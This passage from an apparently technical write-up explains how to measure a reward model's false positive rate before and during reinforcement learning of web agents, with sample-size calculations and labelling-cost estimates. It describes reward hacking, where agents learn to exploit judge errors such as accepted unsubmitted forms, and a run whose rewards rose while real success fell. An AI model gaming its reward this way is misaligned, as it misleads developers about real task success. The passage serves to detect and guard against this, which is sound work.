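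Agreement combines false positives and false negatives, but it is the false positives that an agent can learn to exploit. A developer who can collect only a few labels should therefore measure the false positive rate first, which requires attempts that actually failed.

Suppose that people label a random sample of attempts, that 60 of them turn out to be failures, and that the reward model rejected all 60. If its true false positive rate were $f$, the chance of this result would be $(1-f)^{60}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

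$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 4.9\%.$$

If the reward model gives no false positives on 60 failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below about 5%. The smallest sample that supports this claim is 59 failures. One false positive among the 60 raises the upper limit to 7.7%, and the developer would need 93 failures with only one error to get back below 5%.

Most current judges would not pass. Claude Opus 4.8 had a false positive rate of 11.1% on the OSReward benchmark. At that rate, it would make about seven errors in 60, which puts the upper limit at 21%. A failed test is still useful because the developer finds the problem before training begins and has seven examples of the judge's errors.

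Attempts must be labelled before anyone knows which ones failed, so the full sample has to be larger. If the agent succeeds 42.4% of the time, as WebRL's did at the end, finding 60 failures requires about 104 labelled attempts. At the 47 minutes per attempt that OSReward needed, this is about 80 hours of work. The 44 or so successes in the sample also give a rough estimate of recall. To save time, people could label only the attempts that the reward model accepted, because these include every false positive. That gives the precision directly but leaves out the successes that the model rejected.

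The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Sixty failures, three from each of 20 tasks, may provide little more evidence than 20 independent failures if the judge makes the same mistake on every attempt at a task. With 20 independent failures and no judge errors, the upper limit is 14%. The sample should therefore contain one attempt per task and cover as many sites as possible.

A false positive rate of 5% can be too high for a weak agent. If recall is 80% and the agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, only 46% of the accepted attempts would be real successes. Demonstrations can raise the agent's success rate first, as they did in *OpenWebRL* and *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator*.

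### Repeating the test as the agent changes

The 5% limit applies to the agent that produced the 60 failures. As an invented example, suppose a reward model accepts 1% of ordinary failures and 60% of one particular kind, such as attempts that fill in a form but stop before submitting it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that are unsubmitted forms | 1% | 30% |
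| False positive rate | 1.6% | 18.7% |
| Expected errors among 60 failures | 1 | 11 |
| Chance of no errors among 60 failures | 38% | Practically zero |

Before training, the reward model has a fair chance of passing the test with no errors. Reinforcement learning then makes unsubmitted forms more common, as it did with the early stops described in the previous section, so the earlier test result no longer applies. The run with the undistilled Qwen judge probably went wrong in a similar way, since its rewards kept rising while real success suffered.

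The developer therefore has to draw a new sample from the current agent at intervals. A test after each of eight training phases, the number WebRL used, would require 480 failures. At WebRL's final success rate, finding them would mean labelling about 830 attempts, which would take 650 hours at OSReward's rate. This is much less than labelling a whole training set, but the work recurs, and the "zero human cost" in ZeroGUI's title does not include it.

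Live websites change, so a new sample may be necessary even if the agent stays the same. For example, a redesigned checkout page can show a confirmation message in a new place or before the order has gone through. A reward model that judged the old page correctly may then mark an order as placed when it was not.
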